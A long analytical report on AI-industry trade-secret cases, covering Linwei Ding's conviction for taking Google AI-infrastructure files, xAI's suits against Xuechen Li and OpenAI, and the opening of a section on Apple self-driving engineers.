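In March 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Ding had uploaded more than 500 files containing confidential information. Eleven months later, in a superseding indictment, it raised the number to more than 1,000. Both indictments describe the same account and the same dates, so prosecutors had evidently identified more of what was already in the account. They also expanded the charges from four counts to fourteen, sorted the alleged secrets into seven categories, and added Google's SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines.

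By the time of the trial, prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. That total included 4,374 screenshots. Bloomberg Government's report on the opening statements gives the figure as 14,000 "files", almost certainly a mistake for "pages".

Most of those pages were not part of the charges. Prosecutors identified 105 documents, totaling 2,425 pages, as trade secrets. That total is presumably the source of the "more than two thousand pages" in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*.

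| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in the private account | Prosecutors, 2024 indictment |
| More than 1,000 files | The same, after further investigation | Prosecutors, 2025 indictment |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything uploaded between spring 2022 and spring 2023 | Prosecutors in court, as reported by Courthouse News |
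| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part that prosecutors called trade secrets | Prosecutors at trial, as reported by The Wire China |

The figures are therefore compatible. None of them is a jury finding.

### The jobs in China

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since August 2020. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies, without much success. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that wanted a chief technology officer. He made his first upload that month. In June Yuan offered him the job at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, and he accepted but stayed at Google.

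That August, Yuan asked Ding over WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, whether he knew Google's internal library and could tell Rongshu's software group about it. Ding said he would rather wait until he got back. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding said the documents were subject to confidentiality requirements, but knowledge was not once a person had left the job. This is close to the legal distinction between a company's secrets and an engineer's general skill. His answer, given about ten weeks after he began uploading the documents, also shows that he knew they were confidential.

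Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023. He and Yuan planned a supercomputer for training large language models and looked for investors. None of the firms they met in April 2023 invested. One, Sinovation Ventures, told them the pitch left out too many technical points. Prosecutors argued that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors wanted more detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The timing fits that argument, but it is circumstantial, because prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the documents to anyone.

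Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April 2023. On May 30 he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains and funds startups, on behalf of his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. MiraclePlus asked for a video of the product. Logs from Ding's work computer showed that on August 19 he uploaded a video to his personal account and made it viewable to anyone with the link, and that a MiraclePlus executive opened it three days later. Prosecutors said that in the video he explained technology Google had built. The video appears to be the closest the trial evidence came to showing that Google's technology reached an outsider, though prosecutors did not show that he had passed on any of the 105 documents.

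MiraclePlus also wanted references. Ding listed Aamer Mahmood, a Google vice president who had never met him, and gave a Gmail address that prosecutors said Ding had created. When a MiraclePlus intern wrote to that address to arrange a call, someone replied as Mahmood. The next day Ding downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop. It is not known whether the call took place. MiraclePlus admitted him, and in November 2023 he signed over seven percent of Zhisuan to it in exchange for an investment.

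On November 24, while still a Google employee, he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. One slide described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of AI chips. Another proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and adapt it to China.

### The badge scans

Google required staff to return to the office in 2023. Before one of his trips to China, Ding gave his badge to a junior colleague, whom reports describe as his intern or former intern, and asked her to scan it from time to time. Google's security cameras recorded her scanning it at the entrance to his building on December 4, 6 and 8, 2023.

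Prosecutors presented the badge scanning as a way to hide Ding's second career. The colleague testified that he had not told her he was going to China to raise money. She also said it was not uncommon for employees to scan badges for one another after the return-to-office rule. That suggests a more ordinary reason for the favor, but Ding could have had both motives, since an employee raising money for his own company in Beijing would have had good reason to appear to be in California.

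The badge scans hid Ding's location but did not conceal what he had copied. The uploads that led to the charges had ended seven months earlier. The deception should have been easy to catch, because his laptop was connecting from China while his badge was opening a door in California. Google's system was supposed to alert the security team to that mismatch. The Wire China reported that the company failed to flag it, but not whether the alert failed to go off or someone missed it.

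### Six weeks in December and January

On December 2, 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network, this time to a second personal account. Google's security staff noticed and counted 66 files, some containing information about employees. They worried that he might be about to change jobs and recruit colleagues.

On December 8, Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, interviewed Ding by video at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that he had the impression Ding was not in the office. Ding said that he had saved the files as evidence of his work at Google, and that he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a "self-deletion affidavit" stating that he had searched all his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from his job. Ding did not tell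 Fuller about the earlier uploads or the two Chinese companies, and Fuller closed the case.

On December 14, Ding booked a one-way ticket from San Francisco to Beijing for January 7. Around this time he also downloaded the Google material from his cloud account to his personal computer. The Department of Justice said he did this less than two weeks before he resigned, so it was after he had signed the statement that he no longer had any such information.

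**December 26.** He emailed his manager to resign, giving January 5 as his last day.

**December 28 and 29.** On the 28th, Google's logs recorded Ding trying to open several internal documents, including some he had no permission to view. That night someone outside the company, whose name is not public, told Google about his presentation in Beijing. About an hour later Google suspended his network access.

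At 7:30 the next morning he entered Google's campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. Half an hour later, according to the laptop's logs, he bulk-deleted the PDFs he had made from his notes, emptied the trash folder and deleted the voice-changing program. Half an hour after that, Google locked the laptop remotely.

The company searched his past network activity only after that, and found the uploads from May 2022 to May 2023. Investigators also reviewed the camera footage and saw his colleague with the badge.

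Google staff collected Ding's laptop and phone from his home on January 4, 2024, and the company referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents searched his house early on January 6, the day before his flight. On January 13 they searched his cloud accounts, which still held more than 1,000 of the files.

His deletions on December 29 therefore achieved little. Google had its own logs, and the copies in the cloud were intact.

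### Why the first alert did not expose the earlier uploads

By December 8, Google had a record of every upload and was questioning Ding, who had made them. But the alert concerned a different account and only 66 files. The information about employees suggested to investigators that he might be trying to recruit colleagues. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work, which was plausible for someone worried about his next performance review or job application.

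The older uploads had not set off an alert of their own, partly because of the missing document information that Linton described in testimony, but more because of the volume of records. According to testimony, Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads on company devices recorded about six million events a day, and a broader system called Santa collected about 3 trillion data points. Nobody could read through all of these records looking for something odd, so investigators needed a reason to pull up one person's history.

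Google did have some reason to look further on December 8, and its handling looks weakest here. Fuller thought Ding was somewhere other than the office, and Ding had just admitted moving company files to a private account, yet the company relied on his signed statement that nothing was left. When Google searched his activity on December 29, it found the older uploads within about a day. The search was evidently not difficult, but no one had considered the first incident serious enough to justify one.

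Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That is a harsh judgment in hindsight of a case that began with 66 files, but without the outside tip, Ding might have boarded his January 7 flight with the case closed.

### What each side said he wanted

Prosecutors told the jury that Ding stole to get rich, to make his company succeed and to help organizations controlled by the Chinese government reach their AI goals. Their expert witnesses testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google ten years to develop.

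Prosecutors relied on what Ding did in the autumn of 2023 to connect him to the Chinese government. In November he wrote to the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was willing to invest 10 million yuan. He met officials from a government technology zone in Chongqing. His presentation to investors cited Chinese national policy on AI, and a list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned maker of supercomputers. Around December he applied to a government talent program in Shanghai that offers money and other support to people who bring expertise to China. He wrote in the application that he would help the country build computing infrastructure at an international level.

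The defense said that Ding was an engineer planning to leave a large company and start a small one, and that he had copied notes to remember his own work. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," his lawyer Grant Fondo said in closing. Ding had similarly told the FBI on the morning of the search that he took notes of confidential material "only for my career". The jurors did not hear about that interview because a judge ruled it inadmissible on the grounds that the agents had not read him his rights.

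His lawyers argued at least as hard that the documents were not trade secrets. They said that Google had published some of the technology in patents and that its confidentiality labels made little sense, citing one on a picture of a cartoon. Krsulich compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle. The defense's expert, Steve Novak, testified that he found it "very implausible" that anyone could reproduce Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents.

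Novak may well have been right, but a document can save a competitor years of work even if it isn't enough to build the whole system. A theft charge also doesn't require any transfer or sale. Ding's pitch to investors hurt the defense more, because he was asking them for money based on his ability to copy Google's platform while he had thousands of pages about it in a private account.

### How many trade secrets the jury found

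On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. Prosecutors had charged him twice for each of the seven categories of secrets, once with theft and once with espionage.

The jurors did not necessarily accept all 105 documents, because they had to mark on the verdict form which documents they considered trade secrets that Ding had stolen. In March, in a filing asking for an acquittal or a new trial, his lawyers wrote that the jury had not found 97 of 112 alleged secrets proved, which would leave 15 that it accepted, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026).

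The figure comes from the defense, which lost the case, and its total of 112 does not match the 105 documents reported from the trial. The gap of seven equals the number of categories, so the defense may have counted each category as a secret too. Still, 15 is consistent with the verdict, because a juror could convict on a category after finding a single secret in it. So low a number would also help explain how the jury decided such a technical case in three hours. On the day of the verdict, Miller said Ding had stolen more than a hundred trade secrets, but that was the prosecution's allegation, and if the defense's count is right, the jury found about one in seven proved.

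Disclosing a document could still do harm even if prosecutors did not prove it was a trade secret. Jurors may have doubted that Google protected it well enough, or they may have stopped once they had found enough secrets to support each count.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

In June 2025, before the trial, Chhabria refused to dismiss the espionage charges, but he wrote that it seemed "dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China "as opposed to benefiting himself", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024).

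After the verdict, the timing of the evidence became a problem. To be guilty of espionage, Ding must have had the required intent or knowledge at the time of the theft. Every count in the indictment covered a period that ended on April 17, 2023, but the evidence linking him to Chinese state bodies dated from September to December of that year. Prosecutors therefore had to connect a plan from the autumn with uploads he had made no later than that April.

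They tried to do this in two ways. One was to argue that Ding's later conduct revealed an earlier plan. Casey Boome, a prosecutor, said a reasonable jury could find that Ding had thought of working with Chinese state organizations as early as May 2022. Jurors may infer intent from later conduct, but in May 2022 Ding was talking to Rongshu about a job, and Zhisuan did not yet exist. Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap" at a hearing in May 2026. In June he told the prosecutors it was very hard to conclude that Ding had that intent in April "based on what he did in September or October", as reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

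The prosecutors also argued that Ding committed theft in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. He was already courting state-owned partners by then, so the intent and the act would coincide. At the May hearing, Chhabria said he did not see how "moving the stuff he already stole to a different medium" could count as theft of trade secrets, according to Courthouse News. He also thought that prosecutors had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft, so they could not use it to rescue the verdict. Fondo told him that the prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

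This part of the dispute is closer than the judge suggested. Both criminal statutes cover downloading and possession, so a prosecutor could have tried to build a case around December. But the dates in the indictment ended in April, and the jury had heard about a theft between 2022 and 2023.

On August 20, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He also found the later evidence weak in itself. He wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to be affiliated with the government, and that nothing indicated Ding meant to give the secrets themselves to anyone in the government. At most, Ding had by late 2023 "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

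The dates probably weakened the charges more than the profit motive did. A seller who wants to make money can also know that the buyer will benefit. A state-owned company that bought a working supercomputer would presumably benefit from it, and Chhabria had earlier read "benefit" broadly.

The theft counts did not have this weakness, because the intended beneficiary could be anyone other than Google. In his June ruling, quoted by MLex, Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. He had also rejected a separate request for a new trial, in which the defense claimed prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

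### "Ad hoc, disorganized and feeble"

These words from the August ruling are the closest thing to a judge's opinion of Ding's skill. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* applies them to the theft itself, reporting that the trial evidence showed "his trade secret theft" was ad hoc, disorganized and feeble. But the phrase "his trade secret theft" is Law360's, so Chhabria may have been describing something narrower, such as Ding's attempts to do business with Chinese state bodies.

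Even if the judge was referring to the theft, he was ruling on Ding's intent, not his skill. A disorganized theft looks less like a plan to serve a government. Two lawyers who commented on the decision, Christine Adams and Tony Brown, made that connection in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026), where they wrote that "even a defendant's ineptitude" can undermine proof that someone meant to benefit a foreign state. The word fits the way Ding invented a reference, advertised his copying of Google on a stage and returned to California a month later, but it is a poor description of the uploads, which no one at Google noticed for about nineteen months after the first one.

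### Sentence and appeal

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000, so one of the figures is probably a typing error.

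The prison term is about six months shorter than the one Levandowski received after pleading guilty. Ding was still appealing his convictions in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### The sanctions

On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law signed in January 2023 and aimed at foreign people and organizations that take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The five are Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, two MiraclePlus investment funds and a company owned by one of the funds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. EconoTimes'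 *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reported that, until January 19, 2027, the government would allow certain transactions needed to end existing business.

The State Department could impose these sanctions without a conviction for economic espionage, because the law concerns theft and who gained from it, regardless of whether the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. It sanctioned MiraclePlus because the firm had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, and because Ding had told the firm about his experience with Google's internal technology when he applied, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). No court has found that MiraclePlus knew of the theft. At trial, prosecutors portrayed the firm as one of the parties Ding deceived, using a reference from a vice president he had never met. China's government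 strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

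## Uploading code before joining a rival: Xuechen Li and xAI

Xuechen Li helped build xAI's chatbot, Grok, and accepted a job at OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI says that three days before he resigned, he copied its confidential files to his own storage, and that it found the transfer in its security logs 17 days later. Google had needed an outside tip to find Ding's main uploads. Almost everything public about Li's copying comes from xAI's filings, whereas Ding's case went to trial. Li declined to answer many of xAI's questions because he was also under federal criminal investigation.

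### An early engineer with wide access

Li earned a doctorate in computer science from Stanford in 2024 and joined xAI that February as one of its first 20 or so engineers. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on August 28, he helped develop and train Grok and had access to components across all of xAI's technology. On his first day he signed an agreement to keep the company's information confidential. It also required him, when he left, to return everything, delete any copies on his own devices and let xAI check that he had done so.

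Li's pay included xAI shares and options. xAI arranged the sale of more than $4.7 million of his shares in June 2025 and, at his urging, another $2.2 million in July. xAI said it agreed to the second sale because it wanted to keep him. He received the money, about $7 million in all, on July 23 and July 25. The sales suggest he may have been preparing to leave, but they are weak evidence of theft, since anyone about to quit a private company has good reason to sell shares first.

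### What xAI says he took

xAI alleged that on July 25, the day the second payment arrived, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to physical or online storage that he controlled. In the complaint it did not list the files, say how many there were or identify the storage. It described the material only as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with features better than ChatGPT's, which could save a competitor billions of dollars in research.

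By early September, xAI was accusing Li of stealing its "entire code base", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). In a separate suit against OpenAI, xAI alleged that he had uploaded all of Grok's source code to his personal accounts on iCloud, Apple's storage service, and GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a collection of posts by Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer at Beck Reed Riden.

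xAI listed model weights among its secrets, but it did not specifically allege in the August complaint that Li took them. A competitor with only the source code could study how xAI trains Grok, but would still need data and a great many chips to train a model of its own.

Li resigned on July 28. On August 1, his last day, he signed a termination certificate stating that he had searched for all of xAI's documents and returned them. xAI based a fraud claim on this certificate, arguing that it had let him leave without further investigation because it believed him.

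xAI and OpenAI differ slightly on the timing of Li's move. xAI said Li had accepted OpenAI's offer before he resigned and was due to start on August 19. According to Beck Reed Riden, OpenAI said it made the offer on July 28 and he accepted by August 1. If OpenAI is right, Li copied the files while it was recruiting him but before it offered him the job.

### The handwritten statement

xAI alleged that Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs. Compressing files can be innocent, because it makes a large folder quicker to send. It is harder to see why an engineer about to resign would need to delete system logs.

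Li is the main source for these allegations. xAI said he met its representatives at its law firm's offices on August 14 and 15, with his criminal defense lawyer present, and admitted that he had taken the files intentionally and covered his tracks. He also gave a handwritten statement. Because his lawyer was there, he probably understood what he was admitting.

How much he admitted is less certain, because xAI only paraphrased his statement in its complaint. In one passage, the company wrote that he had admitted misappropriating trade secrets. In its fuller account of the meetings, it wrote that he had admitted taking files, deleting system logs, and renaming and compressing the files, but did not mention trade secrets or browser history. An engineer can admit copying files without conceding that they were trade secrets, as Levandowski did with the 14,000 files from Google's design server.

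### What the security logs showed

xAI said it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine check of the logs from its data loss prevention software. If the review was routine, the trigger was an entry in those logs and nobody had suspected Li before then. xAI did not say what in the logs drew its attention. The software evidently recorded the transfer without stopping it, and its record survived even though Li had deleted his system logs.

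Counting from July 25, the detection lag was 17 days, though it could be longer if that was not the first copying. Judge Rita Lin, who handled xAI's suits against both Li and OpenAI, referred to "one of Li's downloads" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026). Her wording implies that xAI had alleged more than one.

By August 11, Li had been gone from xAI for ten days and was due to start at OpenAI in eight. The certificate may have reassured xAI, as the company claimed, but only briefly.

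xAI emailed Li that day, demanding the files back and a written account of what he had taken. According to xAI, he changed the password to the account that held them after he received the letter. He later left two laptops and a phone with the company as a sign of good faith, although it could not yet look inside them. On August 18 he signed an authorization for forensic experts to copy his devices and accounts.

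The login details Li supplied did not include the new password. xAI also found signs of other accounts he had not listed, some containing its material. Li's lawyer replied that Li did not remember the password or the other accounts. He may have forgotten a week-old password, especially under that much strain, but xAI needed to see this account most. Without access, the company could not check whether he had sent the files elsewhere.

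### Li's side and the restraining order

Li's filings are mainly about the criminal investigation, according to Beck Reed Riden. The day before xAI sued, FBI agents with warrants searched Li, his home, his car and his hotel room. They took three phones, several computers, notebooks, bank receipts and a flash drive. The authorities formally told him he was the subject of a federal investigation.

In those filings he argued that a court should not make him name his devices, his accounts and anyone who might have received the data, because doing so would in effect admit that he had possessed and moved stolen files. He called xAI's demands "wide-ranging, broad-sweeping discovery", designed to supply evidence for law enforcement. The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give self-incriminating answers in civil as well as criminal cases, but in a civil case the refusal can count against them.

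At a hearing on September 2, 2025, Li's lawyer conceded that Lin would issue a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until a fuller hearing. The lawyer objected that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself and that others might require electronics that had already been seized.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025) shows that Lin signed xAI's draft that day with some changes. Li had three business days to surrender his devices and accounts, identify every place where xAI's confidential information had been, and help recover any password he had forgotten. Lin let him buy new devices and open new accounts as long as he moved nothing onto them from the old ones. If he meant to refuse any of the order's requirements on Fifth Amendment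 grounds, he had to say which ones by the next day.

She also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information. He could not discuss generative AI with a competitor's employees either. The order did not forbid OpenAI to employ him, but there was very little work he could do there as an AI researcher.

Lin ruled that xAI's evidence met the standard for an emergency order, but she did not make a final finding that Li had stolen trade secrets. A week later, according to Beck Reed Riden, she ruled that Li had to appear for questioning but could invoke the Fifth Amendment question by question, and she let xAI start seeking evidence from third parties.

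OpenAI withdrew its job offer, but it is unclear when. Tishler puts the withdrawal after the restraining order in one post and shortly after Li accepted the offer in another.

By June 2026 Li had refused, in the suit against him, to say whether he had shared any of xAI's trade secrets with OpenAI. As of early December 2026, no judgment or criminal charge against him was publicly known. The allegations against him have therefore been tested less thoroughly than those against Ding or Levandowski.

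### The case against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI. Eight xAI engineers and executives had left in quick succession that summer, nearly all for OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI alleged that OpenAI had recruited them as part of a scheme to obtain xAI's secrets.

xAI also accused an engineer named Jimmy Fraiture of taking source code. It alleged that he copied the code to a personal device with AirDrop, an Apple feature that sends files wirelessly between nearby devices, the day after he accepted OpenAI's offer and about a month before he started there. It also alleged that he had taken a video of Elon Musk discussing xAI's unannounced plans. OpenAI said Fraiture had deleted any downloaded material before he joined. He did go on to work at OpenAI in a similar role, so the allegations about him were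 potentially more damaging to OpenAI than those about Li.

xAI had less on the other six. Two had kept work chats after leaving and shared information from them with an outsider whom xAI could not identify. Another had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document. A finance executive had been hostile when xAI asked him for a leaving certificate, and xAI accused the remaining two of nothing specific.

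To connect the thefts to OpenAI, xAI pointed out that Li and Fraiture had both exchanged messages with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Around the time of one of Li's downloads, the recruiter had replied "nw!" to a message from Li, but xAI did not know what Li's message said. xAI also alleged that the recruiter had used a cloud storage link to solicit stolen code. OpenAI produced screenshots to show that the link led to an employee benefits packet.

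Beck Reed Riden reports that the amended complaint makes a more serious allegation, that Li used OpenAI's network to access the accounts holding xAI's code and that OpenAI learned of this while onboarding him. This conflicts with OpenAI's statement that he never joined the company and with Lin's statement in January 2026 that "Li never worked at OpenAI." After the first dismissal, Tishler wrote that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received any of its secrets.

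### Why the first version failed

In its *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), OpenAI asked Lin to dismiss the case or strike some of the allegations. xAI then filed an amended complaint, and OpenAI moved to dismiss that too. A motion to dismiss tests whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to a violation. Lin was therefore not weighing evidence at this stage, although Belanger (2026), in *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*, described xAI as having failed to provide it. She assumed that Li and Fraiture had taken code, and considered what xAI alleged that OpenAI had done.

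On February 24, 2026, she ruled that xAI had alleged too little. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News Service. A company misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it, and merely having it is not enough. xAI could also have succeeded by showing that OpenAI had encouraged its employees to steal, but a shared recruiter, an encrypted app and suspicious timing alone did not make that plausible.

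An employer can also be liable for what its employees do as part of their work. Lin had explained in her tentative notice that this would apply only if an employee used the secrets within the scope of the new job and at least partly for the employer's benefit. Li had no job at OpenAI. Fraiture did, but xAI had alleged only that he took the code before he arrived. Lin wrote that inferring use from that alone would be "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession".

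xAI's early success against Li therefore worked against it here. As Tishler points out, the restraining order helped to keep him out of OpenAI, and so xAI could not argue that he had used its code there. In some states a company can argue that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use what he knows, but California courts reject that theory.

Waymo had much more evidence about Uber's own conduct, because Uber's lawyers had seen reports on Levandowski's files before Uber agreed to buy his company.

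Lin also dismissed a claim of unfair competition because it rested on the same allegations, according to Schrager's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. She gave xAI until March 17 to amend its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused, saying xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

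### The interview presentation

xAI's final version focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. He had worked on Grok 4's post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. Much of that work uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. xAI alleged that OpenAI was "lagging" in these areas and knew that its coming update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning, according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*.

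Li's slides allegedly covered xAI's training recipes, which recipes had worked best, and what problems the company had run into. The first page was marked "confidential material". An xAI engineer said the slides disclosed several trade secrets. If so, Li may have given away some of xAI's methods by talking about them, which a log of file transfers would not have recorded.

Lin dismissed this version on June 15, 2026, and did not allow xAI to amend it again. In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she wrote that asking candidates about past work is a routine part of hiring. OpenAI had asked Li to present technical aspects of a project, but xAI offered no facts suggesting that he would have to reveal secrets to do so.

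Lin was also unconvinced that OpenAI's engineers must have recognized that they were hearing trade secrets. xAI had not alleged that Li showed the slides, so he might have used them as notes. It had not given the court a copy, so she could not tell how detailed they were. She thought the engineers could have taken "confidential" to refer to Li's agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment quiet. Even if they understood that the material was confidential to xAI, they might not have known that it met the stricter test for a trade secret.

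Lin's interpretation of the word "confidential" is the least persuasive part of her reasoning. The slides were about how xAI had trained Grok 4, and Li still worked there, so an engineer who saw that label would probably have thought of xAI first. But if Li never showed the first page or read the label aloud, no one could have learned from it that the slides were confidential. Lin contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company allegedly received a report with the biotechnology firm Genentech's name on the cover, along with the words "Confidential" and "Internal Only".

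xAI also asked Lin to draw a conclusion from Li's refusal to say whether he had shared its secrets. She replied that even if his silence implied that he had, it would not show what OpenAI knew.

Lin gave another reason that would have defeated the claim even if OpenAI had known. She wrote that merely hearing a secret is at most a way of acquiring it, and that under the federal act a company acquires a secret only through active conduct. xAI cited a Ninth Circuit decision that used a dictionary definition of "acquire" as coming into possession of something, which could include passive listening. Lin answered that the decision concerned Idaho law and did not rule out distinguishing active conduct from passive listening. On her reading, a company does not misappropriate secrets merely by listening when a candidate volunteers them, though it still could by using or disclosing them.

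On July 13 OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. OpenAI must show that the claim had no reasonable basis and that xAI brought it in bad faith. OpenAI said it had written to xAI before the suit to ask for any factual basis, and that Musk had tweeted about the case before OpenAI's lawyers had a copy of the complaint. Judges rarely award fees on this ground, and xAI can argue that it had real reason for suspicion because an engineer had admitted taking its files while preparing to move to OpenAI.

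Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* that Apple had sued OpenAI over trade secrets only days before the fee request. Apple's complaint, unlike xAI's, includes allegations about OpenAI's own conduct. Apple alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief asked job candidates to bring "actual parts" and prototypes to interviews, and that OpenAI had a supplier carry out Apple's metal-finishing technique. These claims are also untested.

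### Why use inside an AI model is hard to prove

If the suit had gone ahead on the theory that OpenAI used its secrets, xAI would have had to prove that use. A competitor can find such evidence in many products by examining them from the outside. Autodesk, which makes design software, could pursue a claim because a rival's programs had the same odd bugs as its own. In the WeRide self-driving case, a judge gave weight to implausibly fast development. Beck Reed Riden describes both cases and argues that such signs are much harder to interpret in AI.

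Users of a finished AI model see its answers but not the code used to train it. The answers depend on the model's weights, which do not normally reveal whose code or methods the developers used. A sudden improvement is also weak evidence of theft, because AI companies often release better models and may discover the same technique independently, which is legal.

Tishler relies heavily on the fact that developers do not fully understand their own models. She quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability", and a 2025 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar admission. This is only part of the difficulty, because interpretability research tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its answers, while a court would need to know what went into building it. Company records can help show that,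 since code repositories typically record who added which lines and when. If an engineer had copied xAI's code into OpenAI's, an expert might find it by comparing the two, without understanding the model at all.

For stolen code, the main obstacle is getting those records. The accused company holds them and normally has to hand them over only in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the two sides exchange evidence. Before discovery, xAI had to allege facts that made it plausible that OpenAI had used xAI's trade secrets, and the best source of such facts would have been OpenAI's records. Tishler advises companies to study a competitor's products, research papers and patent filings before they sue, but a competitor could use stolen training code without leaving signs in any of them.

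Methods are harder to trace than code. A training recipe may consist of a few settings and a sequence of steps, and an engineer who knows it can implement it in code that shares no lines with the original. The owner must also identify precisely which part is secret. Much of the material that xAI said was in Li's slides concerned methods like these. Even if xAI had been given full access to OpenAI's records and found a similar recipe there, it might not have been able to tell whether the recipe came from Li's presentation or from OpenAI's own experiments.

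## Engineers leaving Apple, Tesla and WeRide with self-driving files

Between 2018 and 2023, federal prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing trade secrets from Apple's self-driving-car project. Tesla and WeRide, a start-up developing self-driving cars for the Chinese market, made similar claims in lawsuits against former employees. Courts have tested most of these allegations less thoroughly than those against Ding. Of the three Apple engineers, only Xiaolang Zhang is known to have pleaded guilty. In WeRide's suit, the judge ruled against the defendants because they had destroyed evidence, and never decided whether they had used WeRide's code.

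### Xiaolang Zhang at Apple

Apple hired Zhang in December 2015 to design and test circuit boards that analyzed data from a car's sensors. About 5,000 of Apple's more than 135,000 full-time employees had permission to know about the project, and about 2,700 could open at least one of its confidential databases. Zhang's job gave him broad access to those databases.

On April 30, 2018, after four weeks of paternity leave that included a trip to China, Zhang told his supervisor he was resigning to be closer to his sick mother there. Later in the meeting he said he would work for Xpeng, a Chinese electric-car maker whose American arm is called XMotors. According to FBI agent Eric Proudfoot's *Criminal Complaint* (2018), the supervisor found Zhang evasive and called in Apple's security staff, who took back his work devices and cut off his access that day.

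Apple checked its logs only after that meeting. In one database, Zhang had generated 3,390 rows of activity on April 28 and 29, compared with 1,484 from July 2017 through March 2018. Badge records and camera footage showed that he was on campus on the night of Saturday, April 28, while he was still on leave. He entered the project's hardware and software labs and left within an hour, carrying a large box, a keyboard and some cables.

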